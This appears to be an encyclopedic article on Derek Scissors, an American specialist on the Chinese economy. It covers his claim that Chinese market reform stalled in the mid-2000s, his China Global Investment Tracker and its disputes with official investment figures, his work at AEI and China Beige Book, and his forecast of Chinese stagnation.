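# Derek Scissors: career and work on the Chinese economy

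## Education, early posts and the Heritage Foundation, to 2013

Derek Scissors is an American specialist on the Chinese economy. He is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a policy research organization in Washington, and chief economist of China Beige Book, a private firm that surveys Chinese companies to measure the economy independently of official statistics. He also compiles the China Global Investment Tracker, a public dataset of large Chinese investments and construction contracts abroad. Other writers cite the tracker's figures and his argument, which he has made since 2008, that China's leaders stopped freeing their economy in the mid-2000s, that growth would suffer as a result, and that the United States should plan accordingly.

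In November 2026 Scissors (2026), in *US-China*, accused Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and others of misreading China's leader, Xi Jinping, who in his view plainly means to make the country less dependent on the rest of the world. That month Scissors also published an AEI report on Chinese investment and building in sub-Saharan Africa and appeared on the business channel CNBC.

### Training and first jobs

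Scissors has a bachelor's degree in economics from the University of Michigan and a master's in economics from the University of Chicago, according to the biography published with a March 2022 interview in The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business. His doctorate, from Stanford University, is in international political economy, the study of how governments and markets shape each other. The field suits his later work, since his best-known essay of these years attributes an economic change to a political one. His published biographies do not give the dissertation's title or year.

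They are also vague about dates before 2008. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created to report on the security effects of economic ties with China, publishes short biographies of its witnesses. USCC's *Derek Scissors*, from 2024, lists his early jobs at the US Department of Defense, where he was an action officer (a staff member who handles a particular subject) for international economics and energy; at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, where he taught economics; and at Intelligence Research Ltd. in London.

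Only the last of these has an end date, August 2008. Scissors was the firm's China economist. An earlier witness biography, USCC's *Dr. Derek Scissors*, calls it a global consulting firm and credits him with writing its *China Weekly Bulletin*, *China Watch* and *China Quarterly Forecast*. Another, USCC's *Dr. Derek Scissors* from February 2010, calls it a political risk firm, meaning one that advises companies on how government actions may affect their business. His clients were mostly executives of Fortune 500 companies with operations in China.

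Scissors also taught a course on the Chinese economy at George Washington University as an adjunct professor. He held the post by February 2010, but it is less clear when he left it. ITIF's *Derek Scissors*, a speaker's page from about 2015 at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, lists him as working at AEI and still teaching the course. So does a biography stamped April 2021 in the online magazine ChinaFile, but its text matches the ITIF page almost word for word, so the date is probably weak evidence that he was still teaching then. USCC's *Derek Scissors*, the commission's biography for a January 2020 hearing, places the teaching before his time at AEI. Most likely, he continued teaching the course after moving to AEI, perhaps into 2015, and had stopped by 2020.

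### At the Heritage Foundation

In August 2008 Scissors joined the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank that tries to influence policy. Its staff write papers for legislators and officials, publish newspaper articles and testify before congressional committees. Heritage reported in *Heritage Experts Make the Case for Conservative Solutions in Congressional Testimonies* that its experts testified 34 times in 2017 and 31 times in 2018.

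Heritage is openly conservative. Its mission statement, which appears in The Washington Times' *The Heritage Foundation*, commits it to principles that include free enterprise and small government. Someone writing about China at Heritage starts from the view that markets should set prices and private owners should run companies. This helps explain why Scissors counts nearly every retreat from that standard as a loss, though it does not make the facts he reports wrong.

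Scissors began as a research fellow for Asia economic policy and rose to senior research fellow, covering India as well as China. By October 21, 2008, he had published a paper on the US-China economic dialogue, which he cited two years later in *Targeting the Yuan*. His Heritage Foundation staff page, *Derek Scissors*, lists ten publications between April 1 and June 15, 2009. They deal with China's stimulus, Japan's economic weakness and India's growing population, and one, dated May 26, launched the investment tracker.

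He often testified before Congress, including to a Senate banking subcommittee about China's currency in April 2010. In December 2011 he testified on "energy-critical elements", which include the rare earth metals, and in June 2012 on clean energy in China and the United States. Versions of the Heritage Foundation's *Derek Scissors* page from 2012 and later list these two subjects. The USCC called him to hearings on Chinese state-owned and state-controlled enterprises in February 2012 and on Chinese investment in the United States in May 2013.

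### The case that reform had stopped

Scissors's main claim in these years was that market reform in China had stopped around 2005 or 2006 and that state-owned enterprises were regaining the economic role they had lost. Market reform means the policies the government adopted from 1978 on, which freed prices, allowed private firms and opened the economy to competition and trade. State-owned enterprises are companies the government owns or controls, and it often protects them from competition.

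He made the case at length in "Deng Undone", an article in the May/June 2009 issue of *Foreign Affairs* named after Deng Xiaoping, the leader who began the reforms. Heritage put the full text on its website as *Liberalization in Reverse* (2009). Newspapers could run a short version, Heritage's *Deng Undone* (2009). Both open by calling 2008 the thirtieth anniversary of the start of market reform "and perhaps the third anniversary" of its end, though he drops the "perhaps" fairly soon.

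Scissors gives a political explanation for why the government abandoned a policy that had worked for a generation. When President Hu Jintao and Premier Wen Jiabao took over in 2002 and 2003, they did what new Chinese leaders normally do and stimulated the economy to strengthen their position. State banks lent more and state bodies invested more, but then the new leaders kept the stimulus going. Growth was fast, helped by easy money around the world, and it created a constituency of officials and businesspeople who wanted more. The Communist Party concluded that it could have growth without the pain of further liberalization.

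Scissors acknowledges that the Chinese state has always spent heavily. Hu's predecessor, Jiang Zemin, also pushed up state investment in 1998, but that was after the Asian financial crisis, whereas Hu and Wen did it from 2002 to 2008 with no slump to fight. Scissors dates the change to 2005 because by then China had carried out most of the tariff cuts and other concessions it had promised in order to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). In his account, the market had been gaining in some places and the state in others until that point, after which only the state advanced.

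Scissors begins his evidence with prices. Wages were largely free, he writes, but the central bank kept interest rates within a narrow compulsory range and let the yuan move against the dollar by no more than 0.5 percent a day. The cabinet set charges for utilities, health care, education and transport. When inflation rose, the government restricted retail food prices. In the first half of 2008 it capped the prices of coal and of oil products such as gasoline, and under an energy plan from late 2007 it kept the right to do so again.

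The price evidence shows that reform was unfinished, but it is weaker evidence of a reversal than it looks. Much of the list describes controls that had never gone away, and Scissors himself writes that the state had always regulated energy tightly. The new items are the food and fuel controls, and the government lifted the fuel caps once world prices fell. The exchange rate moved toward the market in those years. By Scissors's own figures, the yuan rose 16 percent against the dollar in the three years after a small revaluation in July 2005.

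Scissors makes a better argument about privatization, though it is partly about terminology. Foreign observers often called a Chinese company private once it had sold shares, but selling a minority stake leaves the state in charge. Nearly two-thirds of state-owned enterprises and their subsidiaries had brought in other shareholders this way, and about three-quarters of the roughly 1,500 companies on the domestic stock markets were still state-owned. Chinese law required state ownership or control of the national corporations in many industries, including power, oil, telecommunications, shipping, car making and steel. The party moved the same people between government offices and the top jobs in these companies.

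The remaining private firms had to borrow from state-owned banks. The central bank gave those banks annual lending quotas, and the loans followed the government's priorities. Outstanding loans totaled almost $5 trillion at the end of 2008, so lending was a powerful way to steer companies the state did not own. Bonds were not much of an alternative, because the government issued more than a dozen times as many as corporations did.

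But the essay offers only two statistics to show that private business actually declined. The number of individuals who owned businesses fell by 15 percent in 2006, to 26 million, and truly private companies paid less than a tenth of national tax revenue in the first nine months of 2007, with a lower share in early 2008. The first statistic covers a single year, which is too short to establish a trend. The second measures private companies' share of taxes, which can differ from their share of output or jobs, especially in a country where the big taxpayers include state oil and tobacco monopolies.

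The government's intentions were clearest in its competition policy. Beijing was officially "restructuring" industry, which Scissors complains Washington mistook for reform. The aim was to create fewer, larger companies, known as national champions, as Japan and South Korea had done. The government cut the number of telecommunications firms from four to three and merged the country's two big state aviation companies. Only 17 national enterprises remained in oil and petrochemicals, gas, coal, electric power, telecommunications and tobacco combined. The government also favored state companies in oil. It raised taxes on crude production, where three state giants had no competitors, and then subsidized the same three in refining, where they faced small competitors.

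Scissors's strongest evidence for the date is barriers to foreign investment, because he can trace that policy almost month by month. In the fall of 2005 senior party officials argued over the sale of minority stakes in state banks. That October the Carlyle Group, an American private equity firm, agreed to buy the state-owned Xuzhou Construction Machinery Group, but the deal was later undone. In March 2006 the authorities vetoed several sales they had already approved and put more industries off limits as "strategic". By that fall the party had banned any foreign investment that threatened "economic security", which it did not define. The Ministry of Commerce then wrote rules that let it block purchases that threatened economic security or harmed state assets. Regulators told foreign bidders that their offers were below the market price when share prices were high, but when share prices were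 low, the government objected that the market price itself was too low.

Official figures showed foreign investment rising by more than 13 percent in 2007, an obvious difficulty for Scissors's argument. He replies that much of this was Chinese money that had left the country and returned through Hong Kong and offshore centers. He cites the European Union's own count, in which its investment in China fell from about $7.9 billion in 2006 to about $1.5 billion in 2007. He adds that in the first five months of 2008 total reported foreign investment rose 55 percent, while the part that went into fixed assets, such as plants and equipment, fell 4 percent. One trading partner's figures for one year could mislead, but the fixed-asset figures point the same way, and both fit the change in the rules. This is the strongest part of his 2009 case.

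### The predicted cost, and a reply from Taipei

Scissors acknowledges China's gains. By official figures, its economy more than tripled between mid-2002 and mid-2008, and its exports more than quadrupled. But he worried about how this growth was financed. In June 2008 inflation was close to 8 percent while a one-year bank deposit paid barely 4, so savers were losing about 4 percent of their purchasing power a year. Banks lent this money at low rates, and in the short version he calls their loans "effectively free". Urban investment was rising by more than 25 percent a year.

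At that rate investment doubles in a little over three years, while an economy growing at 10 percent takes about seven. The investment figure includes inflation and the growth figure does not, so the real difference is smaller, but investment was still growing faster. It cannot do so indefinitely, and Scissors expected the attempt to end in "crippling waste and a warped, fragile economy". He also expected lasting environmental damage and, without reform, serious economic conflict with the United States.

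Scissors gave no growth rate or year in these two pieces. The commission's 2020 biography credits him with a series of papers in late 2008 that predicted economic stagnation in China, but it also gives no measure or period. These omissions make it harder to check whether the slowdown he expected arrived.

His advice to the new Obama administration was modest by comparison. He opposed protectionism and thought it pointless to demand sweeping privatization from the Communist Party, which saw no need for it. He argued that American negotiators should instead ask for a timetable to free interest rates, exchange rates and energy prices, and for the right of foreigners to invest in state-dominated companies. Above all, he wanted them to press China to let money move freely across its borders. He reasoned that Chinese banks could lend so freely to state firms because savers had nowhere else to put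 their deposits. If savers could send money abroad, the banks would have less to lend at the state's direction.

J. Michael Cole, a writer based in Taipei, responded to Scissors in the Taipei Times in July 2009. Cole thought it awkward for Scissors to advise China's leaders on free markets just after that kind of capitalism had, in Cole's view, set off a global financial crisis. The objection has some force against the advice, because Chinese officials in 2009 could look at Wall Street and conclude that state control of banks had served them well. Scissors partly concedes this when he writes that the crisis would change minds in Beijing only if China recovered more slowly than the United States or needed an American recovery first. But the objection bears only on whether China was wise to stop reforming. Cole agreed that it had stopped, and repeated Scissors's figures on business owners and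 taxes.

Cole also criticized Scissors for largely ignoring the political consequences, though this extended the argument more than it rebutted it. If party officials ran companies that looked private, Chinese investment in Taiwan could bring in the Chinese state. Cole pointed to China Mobile's attempt to buy 12 percent of Far EasTone, Taiwan's second-largest telecommunications operator.

Scissors soon extended this argument to trade. At the U.S. Senate hearing in April 2010, the other witnesses on his panel wanted China to raise the value of its currency. Scissors told the senators that this would achieve little, because state-owned enterprises had more important advantages. Banks gave most of them nearly free money, he said, and because the state owned all the land, its companies could get sites in expensive trading cities quickly and at no cost. He considered protection from competition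 the largest subsidy. Once the government had reserved most of an industry for a few state firms, imports and private Chinese producers had to compete for the minority share that was left. A cheaper American product could take sales only within that share.

This argument is simpler than the one about dates because it requires only that the state held a protected majority of many markets in 2010, not that reform had reversed. But it depends on how firmly Beijing enforced the reservation in each industry, and his spoken statement gave no figures by industry.

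By 2012 an essay at the History News Network had also described pro-market reform in China as "dead for some time", citing state dominance of banking and energy, controlled interest rates and the squeeze on foreign companies. The essay is a second opinion on much of the same evidence that Scissors cited. Scissors did not soften his view as new Chinese leaders settled in. In August 2013 he published a paper warning Washington to be wary of "fake" Chinese economic reform. The last entry on the most recent page of *Derek Scissors*, the Heritage Foundation's list of his work, is a commentary called "Five Myths About China", dated November 6, 2013.

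## The China Global Investment Tracker, 2009 to 2026

"Deng Undone" drew much of its evidence from official Chinese statistics. In May 2009 Scissors began publishing his own figures on what Chinese companies were buying and building abroad.

China's Ministry of Commerce already published yearly totals for outward investment by country, but money routed through Hong Kong distorts the country figures. National policy treats the city as an external customs port, so money that a mainland company sends there counts as investment abroad, and the ministry has to stop tracking it at that point. If the company then buys a factory in Germany, the official figures show an investment in Hong Kong. In *Chinese Investment Still Rising Globally; Tough Choices for the US*, Scissors (2018) told a House of Representatives subcommittee that the ministry assigned more than half of China's outward investment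 to Hong Kong, and that its figures for other countries were often much too low.

Other analysts agree. In *Tracking China's Global Economic Activities*, a Congressional Research Service report, Schwarzenberg (2020) found that offshore centers such as Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands had received as much as three-quarters of China's investment outflow in some years. Some companies route money through these centers to third countries for tax reasons. Others bring it back to China to collect incentives meant for foreigners, the same round trip that Scissors cited in 2009 to discount China's inward investment.

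Capital controls, which limit how much money people and companies can move out of China, distort the figures further. According to the private research firm Rhodium Group's manual for its rival dataset, *China Comprehensive Direct Investment Tracking (CDIT) Methodology* (2024), the controls encourage companies to pass off purely financial transfers as direct investment. Rhodium points out that official outflows rise and fall with exchange rates and interest rates, which would be unusual if most of the money were going into mines and factories.

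### From 250 deals to 4,900

The first edition, Scissors's *China Global Investment Tracker* (2009), covered all attempted transactions over $100 million, including those that failed. One of these was China Aluminum's $20 billion offer for a fifth of the mining company Rio Tinto, the biggest Chinese bid up to that time. It collapsed after Australian regulators stalled it and shareholders criticized it.

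Scissors's *China Global Investment Tracker* (2010) listed more than 250 attempted deals and put the value of the failed ones at over $100 billion. His *China Global Investment Tracker* (2012) listed almost 500. After Scissors moved to AEI, AEI and the Heritage Foundation published the tracker jointly. It had about 2,700 transactions by January 2018. An archived copy of AEI's *China Global Investment Tracker* (2021) from July 2021 listed nearly 4,000. By the end of 2025 the tracker had more than 4,900, according to *Overreach in Minnesota* (2026), an issue of AEI's weekly newsletter.

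These counts are a poor guide to how fast Chinese dealmaking grew. The early counts include failed bids, which later editions list separately. News of construction projects also reaches Scissors slowly, so he keeps adding projects to the totals for past years.

### What counts as a deal

The tracker covers transactions since 2005 worth $100 million or more that Scissors has been able to verify, mainly from company disclosures. Each entry gives the amount, the Chinese parent company, the host country and the sector. He leaves out loans, bonds and anything else that brings neither ownership nor services to the host country, and he revises the list every six months. Readers can check the tracker's total against the individual deals, which they can't do with the ministry's totals because it publishes no individual transactions.

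Scissors separates investment from construction contracts by who owns the result. A company invests when it buys all or part of a foreign business or builds a plant for itself. Under a construction contract, another country pays the company to build something it will not own, such as a railway. The distinction matters most for the Belt and Road Initiative, the infrastructure and trade program that China launched in 2013. In the tracker's figures for 2005 to 2017, Pakistan ranks first in the world for Chinese construction, with $39.8 billion, but is not in the top ten for investment, although journalists often wrote of huge Chinese "investment" there. No rich country is in the top ten for construction.

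The tracker lists a deal as "troubled" if the companies reached a commercial agreement and something non-commercial, usually a host government, then blocked or damaged it. A deal also qualifies after several years of operating losses. By January 2018 the list held well over 200 deals worth about $350 billion, and the United States and Australia accounted for more than a third of the value. Investments fail this way more often than construction contracts. Scissors put the usual yearly damage at about $20 billion for investment and $6 billion to $7 billion for construction.

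Assigning a deal to a country can still be arbitrary. In 2017 a Chinese state company bought Syngenta, a Swiss agricultural technology firm with operations around the world, for $43 billion. The tracker places the whole sum in Switzerland, which made it the top recipient that year. Scissors admitted this was misleading, but he saw no feasible way to value a multinational's assets country by country.

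### What the deals add up to

By the tracker's count, Chinese companies invested $1.04 trillion abroad from 2005 to 2017. The United States received $170.4 billion of this, or 16 percent, well ahead of Australia at $91 billion. About a third of the money went to energy and only 5 percent to technology. From 2014 to 2017, the 70 or so Belt and Road countries together received only slightly more investment than the United States.

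The private share of investment rose from 9 percent in 2010 to 46 percent in 2016, then fell to 36 percent in 2017. "Deng Undone" had described a private sector in retreat. The rise is some evidence against that, but the figures cover only spending abroad, and Scissors argued that the Communist Party could control private firms as completely as state-owned ones.

AEI's *DataPoints*, another of the institute's newsletters, gives totals for 2005 to 2024. Investment and construction together came to $2.5 trillion. The United States was still the top recipient of investment, with $200.7 billion, but only about $30 billion of that had arrived since 2017. Relative to the size of its economy, it had received the least of any country in the top ten. (Dividing $200.7 billion by $2.5 trillion would understate the US share of investment, because the larger number includes construction.)

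Scissors has mostly used these figures to calm fears about Chinese investment. In *China's Steady Global Investment* (2013), he reported that the "tidal wave" of Chinese money some had predicted had not arrived and probably would not. He likewise reported that investment held steady in 2025, after early nervousness about tariffs. Brazil received the most investment that year and Saudi Arabia had the most construction, while investment in the United States remained minor.

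His forecasts have been less accurate than his records. In January 2018 he acknowledged that he had wrongly predicted a retrenchment for 2017. He then forecast that investment in 2018 would stay within the range of the previous two years, because China's foreign exchange reserves had stabilized and Beijing could relax. The tracker's later figures, which Schwarzenberg reproduces, show a fall from $175.6 billion in 2017 to $115.2 billion in 2018 and $68.2 billion in 2019. According to The Week's *Chinese investment around the world has 'plunged' in 2019, study finds* (2019), Scissors attributed the 2019 drop mainly to Beijing's rationing of foreign currency, a pressure he had expected to ease.

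### The quarrel with the ministry

At first Scissors cited the official totals in support of his own. He told the House subcommittee that through 2015 the two totals had never differed by more than 10 percent in a year. His own table shows larger differences in two years. For 2005 he had $10.2 billion and the ministry had $12.3 billion, and for 2007 he had $29.9 billion and the ministry had $26.5 billion.

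The match in later years also depends on the official series used. For 2013, 2014 and 2015, Scissors used ministry figures of $92.7 billion, $107.2 billion and $121.4 billion. The joint totals from the ministry and the foreign exchange regulator in Schwarzenberg's table are higher, at $107.8 billion, $123.1 billion and $145.7 billion, probably because they include financial investment that the government reports months later. The tracker's figures as of 2020 are 17 to 26 percent below those totals. The tracker may still be right about the deals it covers, but its agreement with the ministry figures was weaker support than Scissors suggested.

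The tracker diverged openly from the ministry's data for 2017, showing a rise of almost 9 percent, to $185.4 billion, while the ministry's data pointed to a steep fall, to about $130 billion. Most of the difference came from the purchase of Syngenta. The ministry had left out the bulk of it on the grounds that the buyer had financed it outside China. Scissors thought this unlikely, and considered it absurd in any case for official statistics to omit the country's largest foreign acquisition. He was right that the omission was absurd, but the tracker's rise depended on Syngenta, without which it would have shown a fall of more than 16 percent.

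Scissors similarly argued that investment during the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021, had dropped far more than the Chinese government admitted (The Hub, 2021).

### How much did China invest in 2025?

On September 23, 2026, the ministry and two other agencies announced that China's net outward direct investment had risen 11.1 percent in 2025 to a record $213.58 billion (Yu, 2026, *China's Outbound Investment Hits Record $214 Billion as Mega Deals Disappear*). In July, *What was China's FDI last year?* (Nurmamat, 2026) had given a lower figure of $174 billion.

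Scissors responded the next day with *China's Nonsense on Investing Overseas* (2026). He accepted that the ministry could find $213 billion that had left the mainland. But he wrote that most of it had gone to Hong Kong, and that nobody should think China was "a genuinely global investor at anything like that scale".

Rhodium Group's figures support Scissors. *China's Global Investment Grew in 2025, But Exports Outpaced Offshoring* counts $124 billion of newly announced deals and $73 billion of completed ones.

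| Measure for 2025 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Official total, from Yu | $213.6 billion | Net direct investment leaving the mainland, including money sent to Hong Kong |
| Rhodium Group, announced | $124 billion | New deals, assigned to their final destination |
| Rhodium Group, completed | $73 billion | Deals that went through |
| Tracker, from AEI | "Steady"; the newsletter gives no total | Investments of $100 million or more |

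The gap of about $90 billion between the first two rows comes largely from later flows between parent companies and their foreign subsidiaries, such as loans and profits that the subsidiaries keep. International accounting rules count these flows as direct investment, but Rhodium leaves them out. If a Chinese-owned factory in Vietnam earns $50 million and keeps it, China's outward investment rises by $50 million under those rules, although nobody has bought or built anything. Rhodium attributes the gap to Chinese companies keeping dollars in their overseas subsidiaries instead of bringing them home and converting them into yuan, and finds that the gap has narrowed for three years in a row.

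The official total can be a fair measure of money held abroad even if it is a bad measure of new Chinese factories, mines and takeovers, which most readers think it measures. Scissors also said in 2018 that the ministry added a fixed monthly amount for reinvested profits with no apparent basis, and if it still does, part of the total is an assumption.

The $51 billion between Rhodium's two figures has a simpler explanation. Some deals announced in 2025 will close later, and some have been canceled.

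The tracker and Rhodium would differ even if they found all the same deals. Rhodium requires a stake of at least 10 percent of voting shares, while Scissors counts partial ownership without naming a minimum. Rhodium also looks for investments far below $100 million, some under $100,000, and estimates many of their values. It can spread the value of a large construction project over several years, which probably affects its figure for Brazil. Christoph Nedopil, who studies Chinese finance abroad at the University of Queensland, counted more than $53 billion of Chinese investment in Brazil in 2025, including over $37 billion for a TikTok data center. Rhodium cannot have counted all of that in one year, because it ranks Asia first among regions with only about $40 billion.

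For Belt and Road countries, the official figure is lower than Nedopil's rather than higher. Global Times' *China's outbound direct investment rises 11.1 percent in 2025* (2026) puts direct investment in them at $46.05 billion, while Nedopil puts it at $85.2 billion. One would expect this gap if money passing through Hong Kong were counted as investment there, though some of Nedopil's deals may never happen. His figure for investment and construction combined in these countries, $213.5 billion, is almost exactly the same as the ministry's worldwide total, but only by coincidence.

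### Small deals and unfinished ones

Nedopil's work also tests the $100 million threshold. His Belt and Road reports relied on the tracker for data up to 2023. Since then he has collected his own data, aiming to include projects of about $20 million or more, and has added data for earlier years. In *China Belt and Road Initiative (BRI) Investment Report 2026 H1* (2026), he found $126.4 billion of investment and construction in the first half of 2026. With the tracker's threshold he would have found $122.7 billion, or 3 percent less, a difference he calls relatively minor.

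Leaving out smaller deals has a minor effect on the total but a larger one on the number of deals. The average sizes Nedopil reports imply that roughly two in five of the investments were below $100 million. His test also doesn't cover deals under $20 million, or rich countries, where a small purchase can bring valuable technology. The tracker would miss such small acquisitions, though Scissors himself told the House subcommittee that dozens of them could have the same effect as one huge bid.

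Rhodium makes the same criticism of size and adds that the tracker mixes direct investment with contracts and lending. The claim about lending looks mistaken, since Scissors excludes loans. The tracker lists contracts separately from investment, and he has complained for years about people who confuse the two. But AEI encourages this confusion by advertising a combined total of $2.5 trillion.

A more serious problem is that an announced deal may never go through. Schwarzenberg warned Congress that many trackers record a project's value when it is announced and may not correct the entry if the project shrinks or fails. Scissors partly addresses this by listing troubled deals and revising the data twice a year. The revisions can be large. In January 2018 the tracker showed $170.4 billion of investment for 2016, but by 2020 that figure was $158.2 billion. Deals can take years to fail, as he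 acknowledges, so the most recent figures are the most likely to be too high.

Chinese clean-technology projects in the United States show how large the error could be. Rhodium Group found that by early 2026, companies had canceled, paused or delayed more than half of the investment they had announced since 2022. They reportedly canceled or suspended about 80 percent of battery investment in 2025.

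Completion rates have also been low in Africa, part of which Scissors covered in his November 2026 report. Nedopil counted $33.5 billion of Chinese investment in African Belt and Road countries in the first half of 2026. IntelliNews' *China's Africa investment surge shifts the contest from capital to value* cautions that this is a pipeline of announced projects and signed agreements. Over the same six months, the Ministry of Commerce recorded $17.52 billion of non-financial investment in all Belt and Road countries.

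## The American Enterprise Institute, China Beige Book and the forecast of stagnation

Scissors moved from the Heritage Foundation to AEI around the end of 2013. His last Heritage commentary is from that November, and the magazine Insight (2014) listed him with AEI in its January/February issue. AEI calls itself private, nonpartisan and not-for-profit, and in 2014 about 185 people worked at its Washington headquarters. Like Heritage, it leans right and favors free markets, so Scissors could continue much the same work.

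He was a resident scholar at first, and still had that title in a biography USCC published for a January 2020 hearing. He was a senior fellow by 2022, when The Wire China published *Derek Scissors on the Case for Partial Decoupling*. He was still writing for AEI in November 2026, when he published *Last Chance for Republicans on China*.

He probably began working for China Beige Book in 2015 or 2016. A biography from about 2015 doesn't mention the firm, but in September 2016 Fortune quoted a note that he and the firm's chief executive, Leland Miller, had written to accompany its latest survey (Fortune, 2016). He was chief economist by January 2020. The podcast host Juliette Sellgren introduced him with that title in August 2025, in *Is China Really a Threat?* (Sellgren, 2025), and he probably still holds the post.

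Scissors also served on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), whose *Former Commission Members* lists him for the 2021 and 2022 reports only. According to the USCC, the party leaders in each house of Congress each choose three commissioners for renewable two-year terms, so he appears to have served one term. His biographies do not name the leader who appointed him. In *Opening Statement of Alex Wong, Chairman* (Wong, 2022), the chairman presented the 2022 report as unanimous "once again", so Scissors did not vote against it. Miller joined the commission later and was still a member in 2026.

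### How China Beige Book measures the economy

The firm is modeled on the U.S. Federal Reserve's Beige Book, which summarizes what businesses around the country report about conditions. Miller co-founded the company in 2010. It has hundreds of researchers in China, according to Washington and Lee University's *China Beige Book* (2015). It asks companies about such things as sales, profits, hiring and borrowing, and also surveys bankers. In *China’s Quest for Capital*, Miller (2020) told the USCC that the firm tracked more than 3,300 companies and released data eight times a year. China Beige Book now advertises coverage of more than 4,000 companies in 34 industries.

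A survey like this is most useful for things the government cannot see or would rather not publish. Miller's example was shadow finance, or lending outside the regular banking system. Beijing cracked down on it from 2016 to 2018, and companies reported borrowing less from non-banks. In late 2018, companies reported their worst quarter in three years, and in the second quarter of 2019, non-bank loans reached their highest share of borrowing since the survey began.

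Official credit data did not show this revival. Miller suggested that agencies would find it awkward to report that shadow lending was back because Xi Jinping had personally backed the crackdown. Much of the new money came from state-owned non-bank lenders, so Beijing probably knew about it.

Miller also found that private companies were more likely to borrow than state-owned ones throughout 2019, which fits badly with Scissors's 2009 argument that state-owned enterprises were squeezing private firms out of credit. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the survey counts how many companies borrow, not how much, and a state-owned company might borrow far more at a lower rate.

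The main limit of the China Beige Book survey as a check on official growth is that it shows how many companies report higher sales, but not how much total sales rose. If 60 percent of companies report higher sales, the total may have risen by 1 percent or by 10. The survey can suggest that the economy is weakening when the government reports a recovery, but it cannot easily supply a better growth rate. Outsiders also cannot check much of it, because the company sells its data to clients and does not publish the underlying responses.

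China Beige Book also has a commercial interest in Chinese statistics being unreliable, and Scissors, its chief economist, is one of their best-known critics. The company says it has no bias in either direction. It has sometimes contradicted the pessimists, which is better evidence than its own claim. After China's stock market plunge and currency devaluation in 2015, its survey found that services were strong and that capital spending had picked up slightly. The company reported, "No collapse is nigh" (Charney and Miller, 2015, *China Beige Book Says Pessimism ‘Thoroughly Divorced From Facts’*).

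### Why Scissors expects stagnation

By 2022, Scissors's biographies no longer described stagnation as a prediction. A speaker's page at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce credits him with "chronicling" China's "slide toward economic stagnation" since 2008. The newer wording is easier to defend because a country can slide toward stagnation for a very long time without reaching it.

He gave clearer dates in the August 2025 interview. "In the long term the Chinese are toast", he told Sellgren, mainly because of demography. He cited a United Nations projection that China's population will halve in the next 75 years, and he considers the UN's estimates conservative. Fewer young adults means fewer marriages and fewer babies, and so fewer young adults a generation later. He conceded that this might not matter until 2040, but said that in 50 years China would no longer be important in the world.

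Scissors thinks the government could do much more than it has to encourage births. It was discussing paying parents about $700, which he considers trivial next to the cost of raising a child in a Chinese city. But a baby born now will not work for about two decades, and he argues that Xi has little interest in spending heavily to help a successor.

Demography alone does not explain Scissors's forecast of stagnation, though. A population that halves in 75 years shrinks by about 0.9 percent a year, so if output per person grew by 3 percent a year, the economy would still grow by about 2 percent. The number of workers may fall faster than the population, which would slow growth further, but the forecast still depends heavily on productivity, or how much each worker produces. Debt and state control matter to the forecast because they affect productivity.

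According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026), China's debt passed 300 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025, double the 2008 level, and each extra yuan of borrowing has yielded less and less. Scissors had raised the underlying problem in a 2011 paper for the Heritage Foundation, noting that investment reached almost 49 percent of China's GDP in 2010, more than consumption, whereas Indonesia's share was below 36 percent the year before the Asian financial crisis.

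The comparison with Indonesia is imperfect because Indonesian companies had borrowed heavily from foreigners in foreign currency, while China mostly finances its investment from its own savings. A sudden crisis is therefore less likely in China than a long period in which borrowers spend their income on old debts and banks keep weak companies alive. The second outcome is also closer to what Scissors means by stagnation.

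State control makes the waste harder to stop, because protected state-owned enterprises can borrow cheaply without being efficient. Scissors made this argument in 2009. In the 2025 interview he added a motive, saying that the Communist Party is trying to maximize its chances of staying in power and that Xi is "clearly not trying to make China as wealthy as possible". If he is right, evidence that the present system slows growth may not persuade Xi to change it.

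In *Is China's Economic Power a Paper Tiger?*, Scissors accepted that China's GDP had grown faster than America's for most of the previous forty years, but he questioned the value of that growth. One reason to question it is that GDP includes an apartment building in the year it is built, even if nobody ever moves in.

### How big is China's economy?

He has also objected to comparing economies by purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for differences in prices instead of converting at the market exchange rate. For example, if a haircut costs $30 in Ohio and an equally good one costs 35 yuan in Chengdu, the Chinese haircut is worth $5 at an exchange rate of 7 yuan to the dollar, but $30 under PPP. Because many things are cheaper in China, PPP makes its economy look much larger.

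China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, published Scissors's critique in October 2014, when World Bank and International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections based on PPP showed China about to overtake the United States. Which economy is larger still depends on the method. In *NYT Tells Us China’s Economy is Crashing, Again*, the economist Dean Baker writes that China's economy is now more than one-third larger than America's (Baker, 2026), which is true only by PPP. *Trump said China was headed for 'big trouble'* reports IMF figures at market exchange rates of $15,370 per person for China and more than $95,000 for the United States (Pringle, 2026). Multiplied by population, these figures make China's economy about one-third smaller.

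Both numbers are valid. PPP is better for judging how much Chinese people can consume at home, and market rates for judging what China can buy abroad. Scissors is mostly interested in national power, so his preference for market rates is reasonable, though PPP is also somewhat relevant to power because China pays its soldiers and shipbuilders in yuan. The dispute has little bearing on stagnation because it concerns the size of the economy, and real growth is calculated using a country's own prices.

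### Can anyone trust the growth figures?

Scissors has disputed China's growth figures since at least January 2009, when Beijing reported growth of 9.0 percent for 2008. Scissors (2009) wrote in *The Truth About China's Growth* that the only certain thing about the new numbers was "that they are wrong". He pointed out that in almost every year, all of China's provinces reported faster growth than the country as a whole, which is impossible. But this is better evidence against the provincial figures than against the national ones, because the national statistics bureau published a lower figure than any province and so had presumably discounted some of their claims.

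He also thought Beijing published too quickly. It issued figures two weeks after a quarter ended, which he called impossible in so populous a country, and then revised growth only upward, as when the 2009 figure rose from 8.7 to 9.1 percent. The Heritage Foundation's *China's Suspect Economic Data* includes the complaint about revisions and also tests the growth figures by calculating the GDP deflator, the rise in prices implied by the difference between GDP growth in yuan and reported growth after inflation. For 2010, the deflator was 12.5 percent, far above consumer inflation, but it fell to a reasonable 5.6 percent once Scissors used the revised figures for 2009. The higher result came from comparing new data with unrevised old data and did not show that growth was false.

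Before he became premier, Li Keqiang reportedly called China's GDP figures "for reference only" and named bank lending, rail cargo and electricity use as better guides. In *China Grows 10 Percent Again*, Scissors (2011) considered Li's choice of indicators more valuable than his remark about GDP. The indicators have since become less useful. Services made up 59 percent of Chinese output in the first nine months of 2026, and service businesses such as clinics and software companies ship very little by rail.

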